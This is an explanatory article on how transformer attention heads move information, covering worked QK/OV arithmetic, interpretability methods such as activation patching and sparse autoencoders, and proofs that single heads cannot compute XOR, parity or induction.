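# Attention heads as specialised information movers in transformers, and why one head does not implement a general capability

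## What is an attention head, and how does it move information?

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. At each position in a text, the head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, and adds the result to the model's working state there. Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between words, and a large model has hundreds or even thousands of them (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*).

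Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and people soon began examining trained models to see what individual heads do. Some heads perform narrow tasks that a person can describe, such as reading from the previous word or copying a name that appeared earlier. The model as a whole may still have a general ability, because a general mechanism can consist of parts that each do very little. Or it may have only a collection of narrow tricks that happen to cover the cases anyone has tested. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing fairly precisely what a single head does, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

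### The model around the head

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and up to tens of thousands in large models.

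That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total at a token's position the residual stream. If $x^0$ is the starting vector, the stream after $L$ blocks is

$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where each term is the output of one layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from their work, though they derived it from toy models with at most two layers and attention only.

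Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, made of several heads working in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number in it, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to its original length. It processes each position separately, so it moves no information between them. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. MLP layers also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so a complete account of the heads would still leave most of the model unexplained.

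After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The model uses them to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### One head, step by step

A head has four learned weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each compress a residual-stream vector into a much shorter one, and $W_O$ expands the head's result back to full size.

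Suppose the text "Paris is in" is split into three tokens. We can follow what an invented head does at the third position, where the model has to predict what comes after "in". To keep the example small, the residual stream has six numbers per position and the head's own vectors have four.

The head multiplies the stream at "in" by $W_Q$, which gives a vector called the query. Suppose the query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The head also multiplies the stream at all three positions by $W_K$ to get one key for each: (2, 2, 0, 0) for "Paris", (1, −1, 0, 0) for "is" and (0, 0, 1, 2) for "in". The score of a position is the dot product of the query with its key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, here √4 = 2. For "Paris" the score is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4, and for the other two it is 0.

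Softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

| Token | Score | *e* to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 54.6 | 0.965 |
| is | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |
| in | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |

A token that scores modestly higher than the others gets far more weight. The weights must add up to one, so a head always has to attend to something.

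Next, the head multiplies the stream at each position by $W_V$ to get that position's value. Suppose the values are (2, −1, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "is" and (1, 0, 0, 0) for "in". Their weighted average is about (1.95, −0.95, 0, 0), which is close to the value at "Paris". Finally, $W_O$ expands this average to the six numbers of the stream. If $W_O$ puts the first number in slot five and the second in slot six, the head's output is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.95, −0.95). The model adds that output to the stream at "in". If the stream there held (1, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0), it now holds (1, 0, 0, 3, 1.95, −0.95), which keeps the old contents and adds information that was previously only at "Paris".

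In general, write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ and $d_{\text{head}}$ for the length of the head's own vectors. The attention pattern, meaning the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, is

$$A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

and the vector the head writes at position $i$ is

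$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position read only from itself and earlier positions. The formulas leave out position information and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most modern models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, so that a score can depend on how far apart two tokens are.

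In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both 768 by 768, but each is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64. Everything the head moves from one position to another has to fit in 64 numbers, a twelfth of the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 such heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Elhage and colleagues say that a head is typically about a tenth to a hundredth the size of the stream, and that heads this small can easily write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with one another.

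A head's 64 numbers are few compared with everything the residual stream holds about a token, but far more than it needs to pass along the fact that a passage is in the past tense. Elhage and colleagues remark that heads are in this sense unwieldy for small tasks. All 64 dimensions share a single attention pattern, so a head can't use separate attention weights to fetch the tense from one word and the grammatical person from another.

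The design varies across production models. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. Each head in Llama 3 has its own query and output weights, so the two formulas still describe it.

### Where to read, and what to write

$W_{QK}$ appears only in the first formula, which determines how much weight each position gets. $W_{OV}$ appears only in the second and determines what the head writes given those weights. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and treat their separability as the main thing to understand about heads.

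A single head could help a model name the largest number in a list if its QK circuit gave larger numbers higher attention scores and its OV circuit raised the logit of whichever number the head attended to. If the OV circuit lowered that logit instead, the head would make the model less likely to name the largest number. The attention pattern would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

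The separation becomes precise if we run a model made only of attention layers once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens (normalisation aside), because softmax, the only other nonlinear step, is now fixed. It also follows that if two later positions give the same earlier token the same weight, the head writes the same contribution from that token at both. The reading position can therefore change only the size of that contribution.

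Heads in the same layer also work independently of one another. They all read the same input, and none can use the others' outputs. This is harder to see in standard code, which joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix. But that matrix can be split into one block per head, and the product is then the sum of the heads' individual outputs. A head in a later layer can use an earlier head's output as part of its own query, key or value, which researchers call composition. Composition gives rise to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

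The heads' outputs add exactly, but their effects aren't necessarily independent. Two heads may write vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel, or vectors so similar that one would have been enough. The next MLP layer also applies a nonlinear function to the total.

### Why a high attention weight does not prove that information flowed

A plot of attention weights doesn't show how much each position contributes to a head's output. In the formula for $h_i$, position $j$ contributes its weight multiplied by a value vector, and that vector can be tiny. In the "Paris is in" example, suppose the weights stay the same but the value at "Paris" shrinks a hundredfold, to (0.02, −0.01). "Paris" still gets 96% of the attention, but it now contributes about as much as "in", whose weight is under 2%.

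Trained models often give a token a large attention weight but take little information from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied BERT, an earlier Google model that reads text in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the special token that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vector each token contributed and found that it was generally small for these tokens. Across heads and positions, the more weight the separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). There was almost no such relation for ordinary words.

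The equivalent in today's models is the first token of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B goes to it on a typical prompt. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and attending to a token with a small value vector has little effect. For example, one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the first token, so the head writes a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise.

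In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) split a token's contribution to an attention layer's output into three factors: its attention weight, the length of its vector relative to the output, and how closely the vector's direction matches the output's. They ranked tokens by four measures of importance, deleted them in that order from four language models, and checked how much the models' predictions worsened. Raw attention weight was the worst guide to a token's importance, and the measure using all three factors was the best. They also object to describing the first token as a passive dumping ground, because in their measurements its vector tends to point against those of the other tokens and so damps the output. This seems compatible with the first token's small contribution. Attention weight placed on the first token is taken from the other tokens, which changes the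 output even if the first token supplies nothing of interest.

Heavily attended tokens sometimes supply most of the output, so one can't simply discard them. In models that process images and text, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that a few heavily attended image tokens take 29 to 77% of the attention within the image and supply 3 to 16% of the size of the output. Removing them barely changes the output's direction. But in some Gemma 4 layers, which can attend to only a limited window of tokens, the heavily attended image tokens have values of ordinary size and supply most of the output.

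Information can also move without showing up clearly in the attention plot. A 2026 blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a small transformer whose task is to output the bit stored at a given address in a memory. Flipping the bit at that address changed the answer about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was reading the right cell. Yet with a larger memory, its attention barely concentrated on that cell for most addresses, because the lookup was spread across several heads and layers. After the first layer, the stream at a position also holds information from other tokens, so a head that attends to "is" may be collecting something about "Paris" that an earlier head moved there.

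### How researchers find out what a head does

Observing a head isn't enough to establish what it does, so researchers also intervene on it. The bluntest method is ablation, which means removing a head's output and seeing what the model gets worse at. Researchers do this by replacing the output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. A head's output carries many pieces of information at once, and ablation doesn't show which of them mattered. If the model stops answering "Rome" to "The Colosseum is in", the head may have carried the identity of the building, the fact that the sentence is about a location, or only the fact that the sentence is in English.

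Activation patching narrows down what information a head carries by replacing its output with its output from another prompt. Suppose we run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the head's output, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite that head's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the head carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The language and sentence form were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the shift. What the procedure detects depends on the pair of prompts. If we instead patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, it locates where the model keeps track of the language.

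The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying a value from a run that works into one that doesn't tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the broken run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs two heads together, breaking either one destroys it, but repairing only one restores nothing. If either head is enough alone, repairing one restores the behaviour, but breaking one has no effect. Patching one place at a time can therefore miss interactions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that, in an idealised case with linear connections, single patches can't detect 30% of the possible interactions it considers, up to third order, when two places are involved, and 71% when there are five.

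Direct logit attribution takes less compute because it needs no intervention. The final stream is a sum, so each head's share of a logit is the dot product of its output with the unembedding vector for that token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this method and splits each head's share further by the position it read from. In the "Paris is in" example, if the unembedding vector for "France" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0), the head adds 3.89 to the logit of "France", and 3.86 of that comes from "Paris". *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that places digits in a grid. One head reads the digits already placed in certain columns and lowers the logits for placing them in those columns again. The paper checks this result by ablating such heads. Direct logit attribution omits any effect a head has through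 later layers, which may be nearly all of the effect of a head early in the model.

This evidence shows that a head matters, and sometimes which token it matters for, but not what the numbers in its output represent. To find that out, researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's internal state that correspond to an identifiable property, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Individual entries of a vector rarely work as features, because models represent more properties than they have dimensions.

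The usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a much larger set of directions, typically 16 to 128 times the number of entries in the vector. A penalty keeps only a few directions active at once. The rebuilt vectors are imperfect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate and change the model's normal behaviour. They also list as problems directions that never activate and broad features that crowd out specific ones.

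Features help explain both where a head attends and what it outputs. An attention score multiplies two stream vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, with one at the reading position and one at the position it reads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses these interactions to explain why a head attends where it does. For outputs, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trains autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers, uses the weights to work out which features each head is most responsible for, and reports a manual inspection of the top ten for each of the model's 144 heads.

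## What can one head compute, and what is beyond it?

The current token affects how much information a head moves from an earlier token, but not what information it moves. This makes heads in the first layer quite rigid, because the residual stream at each position holds only the token there and its place in the text.

Elhage and colleagues describe each head in a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers as a table of "skip-trigrams". A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the first two make more or less likely. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the model raises the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". About ten of the twelve heads in their one-layer model mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises the logit of that token.

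This rigidity leads to a characteristic error. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the current token. If "in" and "at" each give "keep" a weight of 0.5, and "keep" would add 4 to each logit at full weight, the head adds the following:

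| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2 | 2 |
| keep … at | 2 | 2 |

So the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Changing the attention weights wouldn't help, because they raise or lower the logits for "mind" and "bay" together. Elhage and colleagues found many errors like this, though they didn't measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions. Other parts of the model can offset them. Adding a second head would fix this error if one head handled "in" and "mind" and the other handled "at" and "bay".

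A table of skip-trigrams still understates what a one-layer model can do. Tokens compete for a fixed total of attention, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose our head gives "keep" a high score, but gives "def", a keyword in Python code, a much higher score and a value vector close to zero. In ordinary prose, the head promotes "mind" after "keep in". If "def" appears anywhere earlier in the text, it takes most of the attention and the head writes almost nothing. The effect of "keep" therefore depends on another token that isn't in the skip-trigram, so reading the table one entry at a time would give the wrong prediction for text that contains code.

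### One head and XOR

Competition makes a head more powerful than a table, but one head still can't compute some simple functions. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the text consists of two bits followed by a question mark, and the model has to give the answer after the question mark. It has one attention layer with one head, and no MLP layer. Write Δ for the logit of the answer "0" minus the logit of the answer "1", so that the model answers "0" when Δ is positive and "1" when it is negative. If the two bits are $x_1$ and $x_2$, then

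$$\Delta = \frac{s_{x_1 x_2}}{d_{x_1 x_2}}, \qquad s_{x_1 x_2} = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$$

The denominator $d$ is the sum that softmax divides by. It is always positive because each of its terms is a power of *e*. The numerator has one term per token. The first, $f_1(x_1)$, is *e* raised to the first token's score, multiplied by the amount that this token's value would add to Δ. The query always comes from the question mark, so $f_1$ depends only on the first bit. Likewise, $f_2$ depends only on the second bit, and $c$, the question mark's own term, is constant.

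All the competition between tokens is in $d$. It can make Δ larger or smaller but can't change its sign, so the answer depends only on the sign of $s$. To compute XOR, the head needs $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ to be positive and $s_{01}$ and $s_{10}$ to be negative, which would make

$$s_{00} - s_{01} - s_{10} + s_{11}$$

positive. But if we write out the four numerators, $c$ appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, and so it cancels. Each of $f_1(0)$, $f_1(1)$, $f_2(0)$ and $f_2(1)$ appears once with each sign, so they cancel too. The total is exactly zero, whatever the weights are, and no single head can compute XOR in this setting.

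Adding a constant bias $b$ toward one answer to Δ doesn't help. The numerator becomes $s + bd$, and $d$ is also a constant plus one term per bit, so the same cancellation happens. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the head's vectors or the model's numerical precision, so a wider head would fail too.

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) proves that one head in this setting can compute exactly the linear threshold functions. Such a function adds up fixed weights for the bits that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them. AND, OR and majority (whether more than half the bits are 1) are all linear threshold functions. For majority, *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer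 and Wałęga, 2026) describes a head that attends equally to every bit. Its output is the fraction of bits that are 1, which the model compares with one half.

### Each extra bit of parity needs another head

XOR is the two-bit case of parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a list is odd. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that in a one-layer, attention-only model, *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1 bits. This holds at any width and numerical precision.

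The impossibility proof extends the XOR argument. With *k* heads, Δ is a sum of *k* fractions. Multiplying Δ by all the denominators, which are positive, keeps its sign and turns it into a sum of products. Each product has *k* factors, one from each head, and each factor depends on at most one bit. With *k* + 1 bits, each product is therefore independent of at least one bit. We then add up the result over all possible inputs, with a plus sign if the number of 1s is even and a minus sign if it is odd. Flipping a bit that a product doesn't depend on leaves the product unchanged but reverses the sign it is given in the sum, so everything cancels and the total is zero. But a model that computed parity correctly would make the total positive.

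Rajaraman and colleagues also show how to build *k* heads that succeed. For two bits, the recipe works with these numbers:

- Head 1 gives a token "1" three times the attention of a token "0". Attending to a "0" contributes 49 to Δ at full weight, and attending to a "1" contributes 25.
- Head 2 gives a "1" twice the attention of a "0". The contributions are −48 for a "0" and −24 for a "1".

Both heads give the question mark almost no attention. If *c* of the two bits are 1, the heads together produce

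$$\Delta = \frac{49 + 13c}{c+1} - \frac{96}{c+2}$$

| Bits that are 1 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | −48 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 31 | −32 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | −24 | 1 | 0 |

With one bit on, for example, head 1 averages one 49 and three 25s, which gives 31. Head 1's output falls with each additional bit that is on, and head 2's rises, so neither follows the XOR pattern. Only their sum does. If we delete either head, the model gives one answer for all inputs.

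Something similar happens in trained models. Viswanathan and colleagues took up the problem because of a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division). A linear readout could recover parity only weakly from any single head's output, but almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. Their theorem gives a reason no single head's output would have been enough. Someone who examined the heads one by one could have concluded that the model doesn't represent parity at all.

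Viswanathan and colleagues show that when a function depends only on how many bits are 1, the number of heads it needs is the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from zero. Majority changes once and needs one head. "Exactly one bit is 1" changes twice, from no to yes and back, and needs two. Parity changes at every step, so it needs as many heads as there are bits, the most of any function of this type. Without help from the rest of the model, a layer with twelve heads, like those in GPT-2 small, could therefore compute the parity of twelve bits but not thirteen.

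Most functions need far more heads. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads are enough for any function of *n* bits, and that almost all such functions need a number that grows at least as fast as $2^n/n^2$. They prove the lower bound by counting how many different functions *k* heads could produce, which is too few when *k* is small, so the proof doesn't identify any particular hard function. Finding a natural function that needs exponentially many heads is still an open problem.

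### Choosing the first or the second of two tokens

The obstacle to computing parity also arises in a task that looks trivial. In *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026) give a model two tokens, then a selector that is either 1 or 2, then a fixed query token. The model should output the first token if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2.

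Whether one head can do this depends on which pairs of tokens occur. Suppose the tokens are names that always appear in alphabetical order, such as "Anna Ben" or "Ben Carl". The second name is then always the one later in the alphabet, so a single head can get every case right by promoting that name whenever the selector is 2, without using the order of the names in the text. Tesfaye and colleagues construct a head that works this way for any set of pairs consistent with some fixed ranking of the tokens.

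If "Ben Anna" can occur as well as "Anna Ben", no ranking works. "Anna" is now the right answer if it comes first and the selector is 1, or if it comes second and the selector is 2. This is XOR again, with the order of the names as one bit and the selector as the other. Tesfaye and colleagues prove that a single head of any width fails whenever the pairs contain a cycle like this, including longer ones such as "Anna Ben", "Ben Carl" and "Carl Anna". When every pair can occur in both orders, their formula for the lowest possible error implies that one head can answer at most 75% of the questions correctly. Two heads can solve the task for any set of pairs, and their vectors don't have to get longer as the number of tokens grows.

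They also trained such models, and gradient descent reliably found perfect one-head solutions when the pairs had no cycles and perfect two-head solutions when they did. One-head models trained on pairs with cycles struggled to reach even the best score possible with one head.

A one-head model could score 100% on alphabetical pairs without having learned to tell first from second. The impossibility proof applies to each pair of names separately, so a model that answers correctly on "Anna Ben" for both selectors must give a wrong answer on "Ben Anna" for at least one of them. A test made only of alphabetical pairs would miss this error and make a narrow trick look like a general ability.

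### How much one layer can bring to one position

The limits on parity and on choosing a token hold for heads of any width. For other tasks, the limit is how much information a single layer can deliver to one position.

One of them is induction, or copying what followed the last earlier occurrence of the current token. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, ask how large a one-layer transformer has to be to do this on a text of *n* tokens. If it has *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits of precision per number, they prove that

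$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof uses two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of *k* bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob has a number *i* and needs to know Alice's *i*-th bit. Alice can send Bob one message, and he can't reply. Since she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message has to contain at least *k* bits of information.

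Now suppose that they have a one-layer transformer that can do induction. They write a text in which Bob's tokens alternate with Alice's:

$$e_1 \; f_1 \; e_2 \; f_2 \; \ldots \; e_k \; f_k \; ?$$

Bob sets $e_i$ to a question mark and all his other tokens to 0. The question mark at the end then appears exactly once earlier, right before $f_i$, so the transformer outputs $f_i$, the bit Bob needs.

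Bob can compute that output from a summary of Alice's tokens. Each head computes a weighted average, so for each head Alice only needs to send the weighted average of her own tokens (*m* numbers) and their total weight (one number). Sending this for all the heads takes about *hmp* bits, up to a constant factor. Bob combines it with his own tokens to get the answer. So *hmp* must be at least proportional to *k*, which is about half of *n*.

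The bound holds no matter what the model does with the heads' output afterwards, so adding an MLP layer doesn't avoid it. Two attention layers, however, can do induction with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For real models, the one-layer bound is loose. With GPT-2 small's twelve heads and 768 numbers per vector, at 16 bits each, the product is about 147,000, far more than the 1,024 tokens the model can read. The theorem shows that a one-layer solution has to keep growing as texts get longer, but not that a single layer of that size would fail at induction on texts that short.

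Combining two facts runs into a similar limit. In the setting of Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, a prompt lists the mothers of *n* people, then the professions of those mothers, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single layer with *H* heads can't answer such questions reliably if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log n$$

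where *d* is the length of each head's output before $W_O$ expands it, and the logarithm is to base two.

In this proof, Faye knows people's professions, Grace knows who everyone's mother is, and Xavier has to say what John's mother does for a living. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen, but Faye has to write her message without knowing that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she has to describe her whole list. An attention layer has the same problem because each head collects information from all the sentences at once. By the time the name "Helen" reaches the end of the prompt, the layer has finished and can't use the name to look up her profession.

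By this formula, a layer with the same dimensions as one in GPT-2 small would become unreliable at about 1,200 people, a list too long to fit in the model's input. Peng and colleagues suspect that models with many layers share this weakness and that it contributes to the false statements these models make, but the theorem covers only one layer.

Longer chains of lookups need more heads as well as more capacity. Rajaraman and colleagues encode parity as a chain in which each lookup determines where the next one starts, and use it to prove that a single layer needs at least as many heads as lookups, at any width. This is only a lower bound, and the number of heads in the one-layer solutions they mention grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

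### When many narrow heads cannot replace a wide one

A few large heads can be better than many small ones, although the results on parity might suggest otherwise. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) give an example in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*. They study the rank of a head, which is the length of its query and key vectors. Most transformers keep this at 64 to 128, even though the width of the residual stream has grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8,192 in Meta's LLaMA.

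In the nearest-neighbour task, the model gets several unit vectors and has to return the one closest to another given vector. A single head can do this if its queries and keys have as many dimensions as the vectors. If $W_{QK}$ is the identity matrix, each score is the dot product of the given vector and a candidate, which is highest for the closest candidate. Scaling up the scores puts nearly all the attention on that candidate, and an identity matrix for $W_{OV}$ copies it to the output.

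A head with keys shorter than the vectors it compares has to compress them first, so two vectors that differ only in what it discards get the same score. Adding more such heads, each keeping different parts of the vectors, is an inefficient way to make up for this. Amsel and colleagues prove that, to reach high accuracy, the number of heads has to grow roughly exponentially with the gap between the width of the vectors and the rank of the heads, even when there are only two vectors to choose from.

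In experiments on transformers trained to perform linear regression on examples in the prompt, models with fewer, wider heads were more accurate than models with the same number of parameters split among more heads.

It isn't clear how much this matters for language. The vectors in the proof point in random directions, so every direction matters equally, which is about the hardest case for a narrow head. A head that only needs to check whether a token is a name may need very few dimensions. Amsel and colleagues cite work on compressing trained transformers, in which replacing weight matrices with lower-rank ones often does no harm. They also show that a second layer lets narrow heads approximate the nearest neighbour on short inputs, but they conjecture that long inputs need full-rank heads at any depth.

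### What MLP layers and earlier layers change

Most of these proofs describe a head working alone, or alongside others in a single layer, on raw tokens. In a real transformer an MLP layer follows, which changes the result for parity. A head that attends equally to all the bits outputs the fraction that are 1. The MLP layer can then pass that fraction through a zigzag function that is high for odd counts and low for even ones. One head is then enough for any fixed number of bits, but the zigzag needs more turns as the input gets longer, so the MLP layer has to grow.

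Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, quantifies the trade-off for the case where the processing after the heads is a ratio of two polynomials. Computing the parity of *n* bits requires the number of heads multiplied by the degree of the polynomials to be at least *n*/4. More processing can therefore replace heads, but either the number of heads or the degree has to grow with *n*.

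Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity at every length, even with an MLP layer. They count how many of the *n* bits would change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all inputs. For parity this average is *n*, but for any function that a fixed one-layer transformer can compute, it grows only about as fast as the square root of *n*. Parity needs at least two layers, and the known two-layer solutions rely on unusual features, such as position information that depends on the total length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer solution that uses ordinary softmax attention and no such features.

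The XOR proof also relies on the head's query coming from a question mark, which is the same for every input. If the model has to answer at the second bit instead, that bit supplies the query, so the head can compare the two bits directly. For example, the exponentiated score could be 3 for the first position if the bits match and 1 if they differ, and 2 for the second position in both cases. With values of 1 at the first position and −1 at the second, the head outputs (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2 when the bits match and (1 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.33 when they differ, so the sign of its output gives their XOR.

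In a deep model, a head also works on the results of earlier layers. The proofs limit what one head can add to those results, but not how much the model's answer can depend on it. If an earlier layer has computed the XOR of two bits and stored it at one position, a later head only has to copy it to the end of the text. Patching that head would change the model's answer, even though the head only moves the result.

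## How do heads combine to do what one head cannot?

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads. An earlier output can affect a later head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues name after the part of the later head that changes. Suppose the later head writes at position $i$ and attends to position $j$:

- In query composition, an earlier head has written something at $i$ that changes the later head's query.
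- In key composition, an earlier head has written something at $j$ that changes the key there.
- In value composition, an earlier head has written something at $j$, and the later head carries it on to $i$.

The first two appear when we multiply out the attention score. Let $x$ be the stream without the earlier head's output, and $h$ that output. Leaving out the scaling, the later head's score is

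$$(x_i + h_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_j + h_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + h_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j + h_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j$$

The first term on the right is the score the two positions would have without the earlier head. The second term is query composition, the third is key composition, and the fourth is both at once.

Value composition doesn't change the later head's attention pattern. If an earlier head at "is" gives "Paris" a weight of 0.9, and a later head at "in" gives "is" a weight of 0.8, then information from "Paris" reaches "in" with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The pair acts like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could form a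 virtual head. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, however, such pairs had little effect on predictions. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head this way, because they make the later head's attention weights depend on tokens at other positions.

### The induction circuit

Induction needs only two heads if they are in different layers. For example, the meaningless text "cup moon salt cup moon" should continue with "salt", the token that followed "moon" the first time.

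The first head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position before and writes that token's identity into the stream. "Salt" now carries a mark that means "comes after moon". The second head, the induction head, works at the last "moon". Its query comes from the current token, and its keys come from the marks, so its score is high where the mark matches "moon". With invented scores, the result is:

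| Position | Token | Mark | Score from the last "moon" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | moon | after "cup" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | salt | after "moon" | 6 | 0.990 |
| 4 | cup | after "salt" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | moon | after "cup" | 0 | 0.002 |

The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 3, which raises the logit of "salt". The QK circuit uses the mark and the OV circuit uses the token itself, so the head can attend to "salt" because of "moon" and still copy "salt".

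This is key composition. The previous-token head adds $h_j = W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$ at position $j$, so the third term of the score becomes

$$x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

which compares the current token with the token before $j$.

Without the marks, the induction head could compare "moon" only with the tokens themselves, so it would attend to the earlier "moon" and predict "moon" again. The previous-token head alone would bring only "cup" to the last position, because that is the token before it.

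The two steps also avoid the one-layer limit that Sanford and colleagues proved. In their argument, Alice has to summarise all her bits without knowing which one Bob needs. The previous-token head writes each of Bob's tokens onto the token of Alice's that follows it. The second layer can then find the right bit by the token written onto it, so Alice no longer has to summarise all of them.

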